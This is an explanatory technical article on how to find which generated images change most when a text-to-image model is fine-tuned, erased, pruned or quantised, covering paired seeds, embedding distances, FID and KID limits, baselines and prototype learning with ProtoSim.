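# Finding which generated images change most after an image model is modified, and naming what they have in common

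## What it means to compare an image generator before and after a change

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. People often alter a generator after its release by training it on their own pictures or shrinking it to run on cheaper hardware. It is fairly easy to check that the alteration had its intended effect, but much harder to find out what else it did to the pictures, because a generator can depict a practically unlimited range of things and nobody can look at all of them.

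Suppose someone fine-tunes a generator (continues its training) on five photographs of one dog, so that it can show that dog on a beach or in a bucket. In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) tested how this kind of change affects the generator's other images. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion on each of ten subjects, one of them a dog, then gave the original and every copy the same 10,000 prompts, drawn from a public collection of prompts by real users. Most of these prompts had nothing to do with the ten subjects, but the images still changed. Often only the colours or a few details changed, but a long tail of images had different content and composition, and some no longer matched their prompts.

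The original network in such a comparison is the base model, and the altered copy is the modified model.

### From a prompt and a seed to an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its developers take captioned images, mix random noise into them, and train a network to predict the noise. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2\right]$$

where $x_t$ is an image with noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, $t$ sets how much noise there is, $c$ is a list of numbers that encodes the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, the network predicts the noise in it, the program removes a part of that, and the cycle repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. Over the years developers have moved most of this work from pixels to a compressed version of the image, as *Image Generation Models* (2026)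 recounts. The other large family, autoregressive generators, builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a text. A method that looks only at finished images can treat both families alike.

The starting noise comes from a seed, a number from which the computer derives all its random draws. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished image as a function of the initial noise and the encoded prompt. If both stay the same and the modified model replaces the base model, any difference between the two images should come from the network's weights. Two images made this way are called paired images. Without pairing, it would be hard to attribute a difference to the modification, because a new seed gives a different image even when the model is unchanged. Pairing does not rule out every other cause, since *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues,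 2026) found that the graphics card and the number of images generated together can also alter the result.

### The changes people make

Customisation means fine-tuning a model on a few images of a new subject or style. In DreamBooth, the best-known recipe, the user labels three to five photographs with a rare word and a class name, roughly "a [rare word] dog", and trains the model on them for about 1,000 steps. Ruiz and colleagues worried that the model would gradually lose the ability to draw other dogs, so they added ordinary dog pictures generated by the original model to the training images. They reported that, with this precaution, large generators learned new subjects without forgetting old ones. Laria and colleagues used the same precaution and still found changes far outside the class it protects.

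Concept erasure does the opposite by altering the weights so that the generator no longer depicts a chosen thing, such as nudity or a living artist's style. It can also impair the generator's ability to depict related things. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), models with the koala erased also had trouble depicting the tree kangaroo. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that erasure based on reference images can damage depictions of unrelated things that share a shape or pose with the target.

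Compression makes a model smaller or faster. Pruning removes parts of the network. *Exceeding Structural Pruning for Diffusion Transformers without Training* (2026) cuts the generator Qwen-Image from 20 billion parameters to 14 billion and then 10 billion. Quantisation keeps the parts but stores their numbers with fewer digits. Developers also tune generators on human preferences. They either train directly on pairs of images where people liked one better, or use a reward model, a network that predicts such judgements. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimising strongly for a reward tends to reduce the variety of the images and make them less like the base model's.

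Researchers already use paired images to evaluate some of these changes. *KLI-Quant* (2026) pairs every image from a quantised model with one that the full-precision model made from the same prompt and initial noise. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) also uses shared noise to compare preference-tuned models with their base models.

In an appendix, Laria and colleagues ran their 10,000 prompts through nine methods, three each for customisation, erasure and quantisation, and found broadly similar shifts from the base model in all of them. They conclude that the effect is inherent to changing weights, but nine methods are limited evidence for such a general claim, and they call the analysis preliminary. A shifted image is also not necessarily worse, since a car of another make on another street may fit the prompt just as well.

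Comparisons of this kind are called *model diffing*. According to LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page, the phrase comes from a post on the researcher Chris Olah's views on AI safety, and the AI company Anthropic popularized it. Anthropic compared the method to reviewing "diffs", the lists of changed lines that programmers check when software is updated. Most such work concerns language models, as in Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), but *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the phrase to image generators.

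### Encoders, embeddings and distance

Comparing 10,000 pairs of images by eye is impractical, so almost every method begins with an encoder, a separate network that turns an image into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called its embedding. Two common encoders are CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained together on captioned images so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings (*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) gives a compact description). Pictures that people would caption alike therefore tend to have similar embeddings too. DINOv2 was trained on images alone to produce similar embeddings for different crops and distortions of the same picture, so its embeddings can also reflect similarities in texture or layout that a caption wouldn't mention.

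The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

If each image were represented by two numbers instead of hundreds, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Identical images have a similarity of 1. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a simple change score for a pair of images.

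Such a score can only be interpreted relative to its encoder. If the encoder learned to ignore some property during training, a modification can change that property in every image while barely affecting the distances. The score also doesn't show how two images differ. A red car that turned blue and a red car that became a red van could be equally far from the original.

### FID and KID

For whole sets of images, researchers mostly report the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. The encoder is Inception, an older image classifier that yields 2,048 numbers per image. FID reduces each set to the mean of its embeddings, $\mu$, and their covariance, $\Sigma$, a table of how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. With $b$ for the base model and $m$ for the modified one,

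$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_b-\mu_m\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_b+\Sigma_m-2\left(\Sigma_b^{1/2}\Sigma_m\Sigma_b^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is the gap between the two averages, and the second compares the spreads. The score depends only on the mean and covariance, so sets with differently shaped distributions may score the same, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) points out.

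Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues proposed the kernel Inception distance (KID) in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018). KID uses the same embeddings but compares images in pairs using the similarity function $k(x,y) = (x \cdot y/d + 1)^3$, where $d$ is the number of entries in an embedding. It is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average across the two. When both sets come from the same source, these terms cancel. The cube makes KID sensitive to lopsidedness as well as to mean and spread.

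Most papers compare generated images with real photographs and treat a low score as a sign of good quality. Laria and colleagues replace the photographs with the base model's images to measure drift, a systematic difference between the two models' outputs. *Quantization-Aware Kalman Estimation for Diffusion Sampling* (2026) does the same for quantised models.

FID needs many images to be reliable. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test halves of one photo collection, where the true distance should be about zero. With 10,000 images they still got an FID of about 8.1, while KID settled near zero with far fewer. The same problem appears in the customisation study, where two sets of 1,000 images from the unmodified model, differing only in their seeds, had an average FID of 31 and a KID of 0.01. After DreamBooth the figures were 46 and 1.41, so the FID of 46 should be compared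 with 31 rather than with zero.

Using more images does not fix the other weakness, as an invented example shows. Suppose the embedding is a single number and ten of 1,000 prompts ask for teapots. The modification moves all ten teapot images from +2 to −2 and leaves the other 990 unchanged, with values spread around 0 with a variance of 1. Measured on the teapots alone, FID is 4² = 16. Measured on all 1,000 images, the mean moves from 0.02 to −0.02, the variance stays the same, and FID is 0.04² = 0.0016. That is less than the FID of about 0.003 expected by chance between two new sets of 1,000 images from the unmodified model. The teapots are a hundredth of the images, and FID here scales with the square of that share, so it is 10,000 times smaller than on the teapots alone. KID shrinks by the same factor, from 304 to 0.0304.

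A modified model could perform worse and still get a better FID or KID score, because these metrics compare sets of images as wholes. Suppose the modified model generated a clock for every teapot prompt and a teapot for every clock prompt, with equal numbers of each prompt. FID and KID between the original and modified sets would both be near zero, even though the before and after images for every prompt would differ greatly.

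Splitting the images by subject reveals some changes that the average hides. Laria and colleagues computed KID separately for each of nineteen prompts. After DreamBooth, it was 0.59 for hands but 3.22 for pedestrians, while the unmodified model's control stayed at 0.01 or below for both. Laria, Han and colleagues found that with real modifications, too, overall FID and KID can stay low while single classes degrade badly.

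### Which images changed, what they share, and what to call it

Splitting by subject can only reveal changes in the subjects someone thought to list. Laria and colleagues also used their generators as classifiers, by checking which class name best helped the network predict the noise in a real photograph. After customisation, some classes lost more than 60 points of accuracy, and the models misclassified vacuum cleaners as microwaves, drills or laptops. Few people who had just taught a model about a lamp or a dog would include vacuum cleaners in their list.

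A method that works without a list has to establish which images changed, what those images have in common, and what a person would call that shared feature. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one does not answer the next.

Scoring and sorting the pairs shows which images changed most, at least in ways the chosen encoder can detect. The top hundred images may still have nothing in common.

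To find what the changed images share, an algorithm has to compare them with one another, and what they share may be unrelated to the subjects of the prompts. In Laria and colleagues' experiments, for example, the background colour of the training photographs affected the colours of generated images, even for unrelated subjects. Someone who sorted those images by subject would find a slight tint in every group and could easily miss that it was a single effect.

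Naming can fail even when both of those steps succeed. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion images with real photographs and split the FID between them into separate directions in the embedding space. The comparison was with photographs rather than a base model, but the naming problem is the same. The paper tried to describe each direction using a list of 24 photographic concepts. The largest direction accounted for 24% of the distance and matched "composition simplicity" fairly well, with a cosine of 0.74. The generated images had fewer objects and less clutter. The third largest direction matched nothing on the list well, with a cosine of 0.17. A longer list of object classes raised the cosine to 0.40 through Dungeness crab, mashed potato and burrito, and the paper calls the direction a food cluster. That name may be right, but a cosine of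 0.40 means that the named classes account for only about 16% of the direction's squared length.

A *group* is a set of images that an algorithm puts together, whether or not anyone can see why. A *prototype* represents a group. It can be an example image from the group or a learned vector, such as an average of embeddings, which may not correspond exactly to any image. A *visual concept* is a visual property that a person can recognise in new images and usually name.

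An algorithm might group images of a foggy harbour, a grey sofa and a snowfield. Averaging their embeddings gives the group a prototype, but the images share a visual concept only if people can tell which new images belong with them, perhaps by their low contrast. If people cannot, the group may still mark a real difference between the two models.

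## Scoring how much each image changed

The most direct way to find the images that a modification changed is to give every pair a change score and sort by it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the prompts. A change in teapots stays hidden if no prompt asks for a teapot, so the list should be long and varied.
2. Choose several seeds for each prompt, and fix the image size, the number of steps and every other setting.
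3. Generate each image twice, once with the base model and once with the modified model.
4. Measure the distance between the two images in each pair, and average it over the seeds of a prompt.
5. Divide the result by a baseline, or subtract the baseline from it.
6. Sort the prompts, take the top of the list, and generate those images again with new seeds.

### Why the same noise gives similar images

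Pairing works because diffusion models, even separately trained ones, tend to turn the same noise into similar images. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared seven generators that differed in architecture and training method. All were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers fed the same 10,000 noise patterns to each generator and counted two images as a match if an encoder built to detect copied images gave them a similarity above 0.6. Even the two least similar generators matched on 70% of the noise patterns. The group, which first reported this effect in 2023, found little of it in GANs and variational autoencoders, two older families that turn noise into an image in a single pass.

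Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, offer an explanation. Every denoising network tries to learn the best guess at the clean image behind a noisy one, and that guess depends only on the training images. When there is a lot of noise, it depends mostly on their average and on how their pixels vary together. In a simplified model that uses nothing else, the finished image is

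$$x = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} z$$

where $z$ is the starting noise scaled to a variance of 1, $\mu$ is the average training image and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the pixels. Two large sets of face photographs have almost the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so the same noise leads to almost the same face. Wang and colleagues trained networks on two sets of 30,000 faces with no photograph in common. The networks' images resembled each other, and they also resembled the prediction of this formula. When the researchers split the photographs so that the averages or variances differed, the networks agreed much less.

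A modified model also has the advantage of starting as a copy of the base model, so every pair of images is identical until the weights change. But after long training, most pairs can stop matching. Zhang and colleagues also tested four successive versions of Stable Diffusion with one prompt, an astronaut riding a horse, and 1,000 noise patterns, this time counting a pair as a match if its similarity was at least 0.4. Versions 1-3 and 1-4, which both continue from version 1-2 and were trained on the same data according to the paper, matched on 63% of the noise patterns. Any two of versions 1-1, 1-2 and 1-3 matched on less than 21%, even though each version continues from the one before. A DreamBooth run of about 1,000 steps is far shorter than the training that separates these versions, so more of its pairs should still match.

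Pairing also works less well when models memorise their training images. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), two models trained on separate sets of 1,000 images or fewer agreed on coarse structure but diverged on the details, which form when little noise is left. With 10,000 images or more, they largely agreed. Removing training data can have little effect on the images if enough remains. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) reports strikingly similar images from the same seeds after retraining a model from scratch without a random 40% of its data.

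Images from autoregressive generators are harder to pair. These generators build an image through a sequence of random choices, as Wang and colleagues note, so a tiny change in the weights can change an early choice and therefore everything that follows.

Some diffusion samplers (the programs that remove the noise step by step) also add fresh noise at each step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, tested the effect of this added noise on two small face generators trained on different photographs. The generators' images had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 when both received the same sequence of added noise, and 0.02 when the sequences differed. Changing the starting noise while keeping the sequence still gave 0.89. With a sampler like this one, fixing only the starting noise therefore does not pair the images.

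When both images in a pair use the same noise, fairly small effects become visible. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) compared the effects of changing the seed and changing one style word in the prompt. The median distance between the generator's compressed versions of the images was about 1 for a new seed and about 0.25 for a new style word. Without pairing, the variation between seeds could easily hide a change as small as the style word's. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) uses pairs to judge concept erasure, which should ideally remove only the unwanted concept and keep the image's layout.

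### Pixels, LPIPS, CLIP and DINOv2

Pixel distance is the average difference between the colour values at the same position in the two images. It takes little compute and needs no encoder, but it weights changes by area. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 255. If an object that fills 2% of the picture disappears, and the values there change by 100 on average, the pixel distance is 2. If the whole picture gets brighter by 5, which few viewers would notice, the distance is 5.

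LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, puts both images through an image-recognition network and compares what the network computes at each position, in several layers:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i}\left\| w_l \odot \left(f_l(x)_i - f_l(y)_i\right)\right\|^2$$

Here $f_l(x)_i$ is the list of features in layer $l$ at position $i$, scaled to length 1, and $N_l$ is the number of positions. The weights $w_l$, which multiply the features one by one, come from experiments in which people judged which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. LPIPS scores for changes in blur and texture are much like people's judgments. But LPIPS compares the images position by position, so an object that moved counts as a large change. Mirror images are an extreme case. Zhang and colleagues found that versions 1-3 and 1-4 of Stable Diffusion sometimes made the same picture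 flipped left to right.

CLIP distance is less sensitive to position, but it can miss details that captions usually leave out, such as whether there are six or seven chairs or which side of the table they stand on.

DINOv2 distance catches more of the shape and texture. But its training included images with altered colours, so it may understate a tint. Used alone, it might give a low rank to the colour shifts that customisation can cause, which pixel distance would pick up. It makes sense to rank the pairs by at least two distances and look at those where the rankings disagree.

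### Removing training images and regenerating

Researchers who study which training images matter for a generated image use the same kind of comparison. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) estimated how strongly each training image influenced a given generated one. They removed the most influential images, retrained the model, generated the picture again from the same seed and measured the pixel distance over 60 such pictures. They concluded that the removed images had a significant effect. Retraining changes the pictures a little whichever images are removed, so the 2026 paper on mirrored unlearning uses the removal of random training images as its baseline.

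Dai and Gifford (2023), in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, show how large such a baseline can be. They trained seven small generators on handwritten digits, with each digit in the training data of only three, and averaged the predictions of all seven at each step. To remove a digit, they switched off the three generators trained on it. They made 3,000 images with all seven generators, then regenerated each image from the same noise with each digit removed in turn. Removing the digit shown in the image turned it into a different digit 93% of the time, but removing an unrelated digit also did so 43% of the time. Dai and Gifford could not tell how much of the 43% came from the missing training data and how much from averaging four generators instead of seven.

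All paired comparisons have a limit, because a modification could change every image without changing the range of possible images. Suppose the base model draws a terrier from seed 1 and a poodle from seed 2, and the modified model swaps them. Both pairs get high change scores, but someone who asks the modified model for a dog is just as likely to get a terrier as before. A high score is therefore a reason to look for drift in the range of images, but it does not establish that drift occurred.

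Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, predict how each image will change before anyone retrains the model. Suppose a small share of new images joins the base model's training data. For a noisy image $z$ at a given noise level, let $u(z)$ be the direction in which the base model pushes $z$ to make it more like its training images, and let $v(z)$ be the direction for a model trained on the new images alone. As the share of new images grows from zero, the base model's direction changes at the rate

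$$\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\bigl[v(z)-u(z)\bigr]$$

where $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the probability densities of $z$ under the old and the new images once that amount of noise is mixed in. The change is largest where a noisy image looks more like the new training images than the old ones. Following these changes along the whole path from noise to picture gives a predicted change for each seed.

Scarvelis and Solomon tested this on a generator of faces and a generator of handwritten digits, adding photographs of old men to the first and typeset digits to the second. The median correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.46 for faces and 0.31 for digits after retraining, and 0.66 for faces and 0.51 for digits after fine-tuning on the new images alone. A simpler method, which matched the base model's images to the new images and used the lines between matched pairs as its prediction, reached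 0.34 for faces and 0.42 for digits after fine-tuning, so the gain on digits was modest. Both generators are small and take no text prompts, and the researchers describe the predictions as coarse.

The formula may also help explain why unrelated images change. At high noise levels, almost every noisy image is about equally probable under both sets, so the first steps of generating every image, which determine its broad layout and colours, shift slightly towards the average of the new photographs.

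### Variation between seeds, and a placebo

The cheapest baseline is the variation between seeds in the base model. If $b_k$ and $m_k$ are the base and modified images from seed $k$, and there are $K$ seeds for a prompt, then

$$\text{paired distance}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} d(b_k,m_k), \qquad \text{seed distance}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k} d(b_j,b_k)$$

The seed distance requires no new images, because the base model has already made them. An invented example shows what it does to a ranking:

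| Prompt | Paired distance | Seed distance | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a crowded market | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.07 | 0.02 |
| B: a stop sign on a white wall | 0.15 | 0.03 | 5.00 | 0.12 |

The raw distance ranks A first, but the ratio ranks B first. The base model draws a different market for every seed, and the modified model's market is about as far from its partner as any two of the base model's markets are from each other, so the base model may have been able to draw it too. The stop sign hardly varies between seeds, so a distance of 0.15 puts it well outside the base model's usual range.

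Subtraction gives the same order here, but the two methods can rank prompts differently. A third prompt with a paired distance of 0.02 and a seed distance of 0.002 would have a ratio of 10 and rank first, even though the change might be invisible. Requiring a minimum paired distance prevents this.

The seed distance serves only as a reference for judging the paired distance. An unmodified copy of the base model would have a paired distance of zero for the market, and a small modification might give 0.05. A ratio near 1 therefore means that same-seed images from the two models differ about as much as base-model images with different seeds, not that the modification had no effect. Only a comparison of many images can then show whether the markets differ systematically. In DriftScope, Laria and colleagues include a control of this kind, comparing two sets of base-model images that differ only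 in their seeds.

Some seeds are also less stable than others. Wang and colleagues used the covariance of the training photographs and the size of the training set to predict which of 1,000 seeds would give the least consistent images across two separately trained networks. Their predictions correlated only weakly with the actual differences (rank correlation 0.33), but this is one more reason to average over several seeds before calling a prompt sensitive.

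A placebo modification measures how much the images change because of chance in the training run. Fine-tuning is partly random, since the program shuffles the training images and draws new noise for them at every step. The placebo repeats the fine-tuning on the same images in another random order. It needs a new training seed because Stable Diffusion XL behaves deterministically when the seeds and settings stay the same, according to *Quantitative Comparison of Fine-Tuning Techniques for Pretrained Latent Diffusion Models* (2025).

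The distance between the two fine-tuned copies' images, for the same prompt and image seed, shows how much the random order alone can change an image. The stop sign, for example, had a paired distance of 0.15. If the two copies' images of it are 0.14 apart, the second run changed the sign differently from the first, and an explanation based on the training photographs is unlikely to be correct. If they are 0.02 apart, both runs made nearly the same change.

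Versions 1-3 and 1-4 of Stable Diffusion are close to a natural placebo, yet their images failed to match on 37% of the noise patterns, so chance can evidently change many images over a long training run. Zhang and colleagues suspect that random changes to the training images, such as mirroring, account for part of the mismatch.

The placebo requires a second training run, and it cannot separate the effect of these particular photographs from the effect of fine-tuning on any photographs. Separating them would require fine-tuning another copy of the model on unrelated photographs. The placebo does not apply to simple rounding of the weights, which involves no randomness and so produces the same model every time.

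### Why the top of the ranking exaggerates

A prompt can rank high because the modification affects it strongly or because its seeds happened to produce unusually large changes. Both usually contribute to the highest scores, so these scores overstate the typical change for those prompts.

The effect can be large. Suppose a modification changes the images for 10,000 prompts equally, with a true average distance of 0.15 for each prompt, and the choice of seeds adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the measured distances. If the error is normally distributed, the top 100 prompts will average about 0.28. They will look nearly twice as sensitive as the rest, but with new seeds they will average 0.15. If the prompts differ, and their true averages also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the top 100 will average about 0.34 at first and 0.24 with new seeds, which is the figure to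 report.

More seeds per prompt reduce the effect of luck but don't eliminate it, so the regeneration in the last step of the procedure is always necessary. Regeneration also produces the held-out images required later for the significance tests on groups.

New seeds do not correct for prompts whose images change a lot under any modification. Crowded scenes, for example, have many details that can shift, so they will score high again. Someone reading the top of a raw ranking might conclude that the fine-tuning affected crowds in particular, when any fine-tuning would have done the same. The baselines guard against this mistake.

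### The images most affected by pruning

Researchers isolated the images most affected by modifying a classifier, and asked people what those images had in common, before they did the same for today's image generators. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks that label photographs, setting between 30% and 90% of the weights to zero. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 class labels, average accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 72.60% at the highest level of pruning. The researchers wanted to know whether a few images accounted for most of that loss.

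Two networks can label the same photograph differently just because their training runs differed. To reduce this problem, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 for each level of pruning, and took the most common label that each set of 30 gave to a test image. If this label differed between the pruned and unpruned sets, they called the image a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE. The method doesn't use the correct label. On ImageNet, it found 1,819 PIEs at 30% pruning and 5,136, about a tenth of the test images, at 90%.

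In the human study, 85 people looked at 1,230 ImageNet photographs, a balanced mix of PIEs and others, without knowing which were which. They recorded whether each one had certain attributes:

| Attribute | Other images | PIEs |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 8.90% | 20.05% |
| Several objects | 39.53% | 59.15% |
| Blur, overlaid text, black and white and similar | 14.37% | 13.72% |
| Class very close to another class | 8.9% | 43.55% |
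| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract depiction | 3.43% | 5.76% |

Images from different classes share most of these attributes. A canoe photographed with its paddle and a desktop computer photographed with its screen and mouse belong to different classes, but both images show several objects that could each be the right answer. Hooker and colleagues also tested each class and found that at 90% pruning, accuracy on 637 classes had shifted significantly relative to the average. A list of those classes would not have shown that having several objects in one image was part of the problem.

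The study has no true placebo, though one would probably have been useful. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.65%, yet it produced 2,019 PIEs, more than pruning 30% of the weights did. Unpruned networks labelled only 39.81% of the PIEs correctly, compared with 76.75% of all test images. Many PIEs may be hard photographs on which any two sets of networks would disagree.

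Later work on generators found similarly uneven losses. Laria and colleagues saw accuracy drop by up to 18.9 points on individual classes after one mild concept erasure. Testing by class cannot reveal a property such as "several objects", which the human study could reveal only because someone had listed that attribute.

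## Learning prototypes from the images of both models

Unlike the pruning study, prototype learning does not need a list of attributes. An algorithm goes through the images of both models and learns a set of vectors, each representing something that many images or parts of images share. Counting how often each vector occurs in each model's images then shows what became more or less common.

In *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison*, Van Noord (2023) developed a method of this kind, ProtoSim, to find out how collections of photographs differ. ProtoSim needs only images, so it can also compare the outputs of two generators.

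### How ProtoSim works

ProtoSim is an extra layer at the end of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small squares and turns each square into a vector called a token. Van Noord's transformer uses a 14 × 14 grid, which gives 196 tokens, and adds a class token that represents the whole image. The network combines information across tokens, so the token for a square on a dog's ear can contain information about the whole head.

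The layer contains $K$ prototypes, which are vectors of the same length as a token. Let $z$ be a table with one token per row and $p$ a table with one prototype per row. In its simplest form the layer computes

$$a=\mathrm{softmax}(p z^\top),\qquad \hat z=a^\top p$$

The product $pz^\top$ contains a score for each pair of prototype and token, and the score is high when the two vectors point the same way. For each token, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then replaces the token with the weighted average of the prototypes.

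Suppose a token is (1, 2) and there are three prototypes, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The scores are 2, 4 and 3, the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the weighted average is about (0.42, 1.58). This average blends all three prototypes, so it can't be used to count how often each one occurs. Van Noord therefore uses a variant called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and can then pick the prototype with the highest score. The token would become (0, 2) in 67% of draws, (1, 1) in 24% and (2, 0) in 9%.

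A hard choice like this normally blocks training, because moving a prototype slightly usually leaves the choice unchanged and so doesn't show which direction would be an improvement. Gumbel-softmax uses the hard choice to compute the output and the smooth weights to compute the corrections to the prototypes. Van Noord trains with blends for 15 passes through the images and with hard choices for another five.

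The training objective comes from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output:

$$\min_{\theta_s}\sum_{x\in\{x_1^g,x_2^g\}}\ \sum_{x'\in V,\ x'\neq x}H\bigl(P_t(x),P_s(x')\bigr),\qquad H(a,b)=-\sum_i a_i\log b_i$$

$x_1^g$ and $x_2^g$ are two large crops, $V$ is a set of altered crops that includes smaller ones, and $\theta_s$ is the student's trainable parameters. The teacher and student output lists of probabilities, $P_t$ and $P_s$. $H$ is small when the student gives high probability to the same entries as the teacher. The student may receive a crop that shows only a paw and have to match the teacher's output for a crop that shows most of the dog. Both outputs pass through the prototypes, so the prototypes have to preserve whatever distinguishes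 one image from another. Van Noord keeps the transformer's weights fixed during this training and uses no labels.

Training of this kind can collapse, with every token assigned to the same prototype. The teacher's and student's outputs would then match for every image, but the prototypes would be useless. DINO guards against this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs and then sharpening them, so that giving the same output for every image no longer gives a low loss. The noise in Gumbel-softmax should also help, since it sometimes assigns a token to a less similar prototype. Van Noord also tracked the average cosine similarity between prototypes, which would rise if they were becoming more alike. But nothing in the objective spreads the images evenly across the prototypes, and most prototypes can go unused even when they are very different from each other, so it is worth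 counting how many are used.

The method produces a list of prototypes and, for each image, a map showing which prototype replaced each token. A person still has to look at the images to work out what a prototype represents, which van Noord names as a limitation.

### What ProtoSim found in photographs

Van Noord calls a prototype specific to one set when over 95% of its occurrences fall in that set, and shared otherwise. The first test compared ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, with PASS, which has about 1.4 million. The answer was partly known because PASS was designed as an alternative to ImageNet that contains no people, so prototypes of people should occur almost only in ImageNet.

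For the ImageNet prototypes that showed people, over 99% of the matching images came from ImageNet. By looking at the exceptions, van Noord found PASS images of a man with a beach ball photographed from behind, nude statues and a faded Polaroid of a person. Prototypes found mostly in PASS showed flowers, narrow alleys and sunsets behind dark silhouettes. PASS evidently has more landscapes than ImageNet, a difference that has little to do with PASS's design goal.

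The second test, which had no known answer, compared three art collections. Prototypes from the Metropolitan Museum's images included vases seen from above and Egyptian wall carvings, while those from the Rijksmuseum included natural history drawings. Other prototypes reflected the museum photographers' habits, such as placing a tape measure or a colour chart beside the object.

The 95% rule is also unreliable when the collections differ in size. The Met set has over 400,000 images, while SemArt, a collection of mostly European paintings, has 21,000. Without a correction for size, a comparison of those two alone would place about 95% of a prototype's occurrences in the Met set even if it appeared at the same rate in both. Paired images avoid this problem because both sets are the same size.

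These collections all came from different sources and differ far more than a generator and its fine-tuned copy usually do. Van Noord's results show that ProtoSim can find large differences nobody listed in advance, but not how small a difference it can detect.

### Applying it to a base and a modified model

No published study appears to learn prototypes from images made before and after a model is modified. The procedure described here combines published parts and is untested on generators.

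Some studies come close to learning prototypes from both models' images. In *DriftScope*, Laria and colleagues made a prototype for each class on a list by averaging the CLIP embeddings of 240 generated images, then checked whether test images were still closest to the right prototype. These prototypes can reveal damage only to the listed classes. *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools* (2024) used a diffusion model to find the most typical patches in a photo collection, and compared the clusters of patches it found before and after fine-tuning. The clusters found after fine-tuning included post-boxes. But the patches came from the photographs, so the comparison shows how the mining improved, not how the model's generated images changed.

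For two generators, the procedure would be:

1. Make paired images from many prompts and save them all in the same format.
2. Pool the images and train ProtoSim on them without marking which model made which.
3. For each prototype, count the images in each set that contain it at least once.
4. Rank the prototypes by how much their frequency changed.
5. For the top prototypes, look at the images that match best.

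Image compression can change which prototypes match an image. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) tested ProtoPNet, a classifier that explains its answers through prototypes, on photographs with and without JPEG artefacts. The best-matching prototypes generally differed between the two versions. If only the modified model's images were saved as JPEGs, the comparison might find drift caused by compression.

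Step 3 counts images rather than squares because a clear sky can fill a hundred squares of one image. If the program counted squares, a few images with large skies would outweigh many images with small birds.

An invented comparison of 10,000 pairs might give these counts:

| Prototype | Base images | Modified images | Change in frequency | Modified model's share | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: soft window light | 300 | 600 | +3.00 points | 66.7% | 10.2 |
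| B: brass lamps | 1 | 29 | +0.28 points | 96.7% | 5.1 |
| C: blurred background | 4,000 | 4,050 | +0.50 points | 50.3% | 0.7 |
| D: striped awnings | 0 | 3 | +0.03 points | 100% | 1.7 |

The 95% rule selects B and D but misses A, which rose from 3% to 6% of the images, by far the largest rise in the table. To pass, a prototype has to occur 19 times as often in one set as in the other, so A would have to rise from 3% to 57%. A prototype that starts above about 5.3% could never pass by becoming more common, because it would have to appear in more than 100% of the modified images. The rule also selects D based on only three images.

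Ranking by change in frequency puts A first, but it also puts C above B. The last column helps to correct this. It uses a formula from a method that *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes for comparing generated images with training images:

$$z=\frac{P_m-P_b}{\sqrt{P(1-P)\left(\frac{1}{N_m}+\frac{1}{N_b}\right)}}$$

$P_m$ and $P_b$ are the prototype's frequencies in the two sets, $P$ is its frequency in the pool, and $N_m$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of images. The denominator estimates how much the difference would vary by chance. A rise of half a percentage point could easily be chance for a prototype that occurs in 40% of images, but a rise from 1 image to 29 is unlikely to be.

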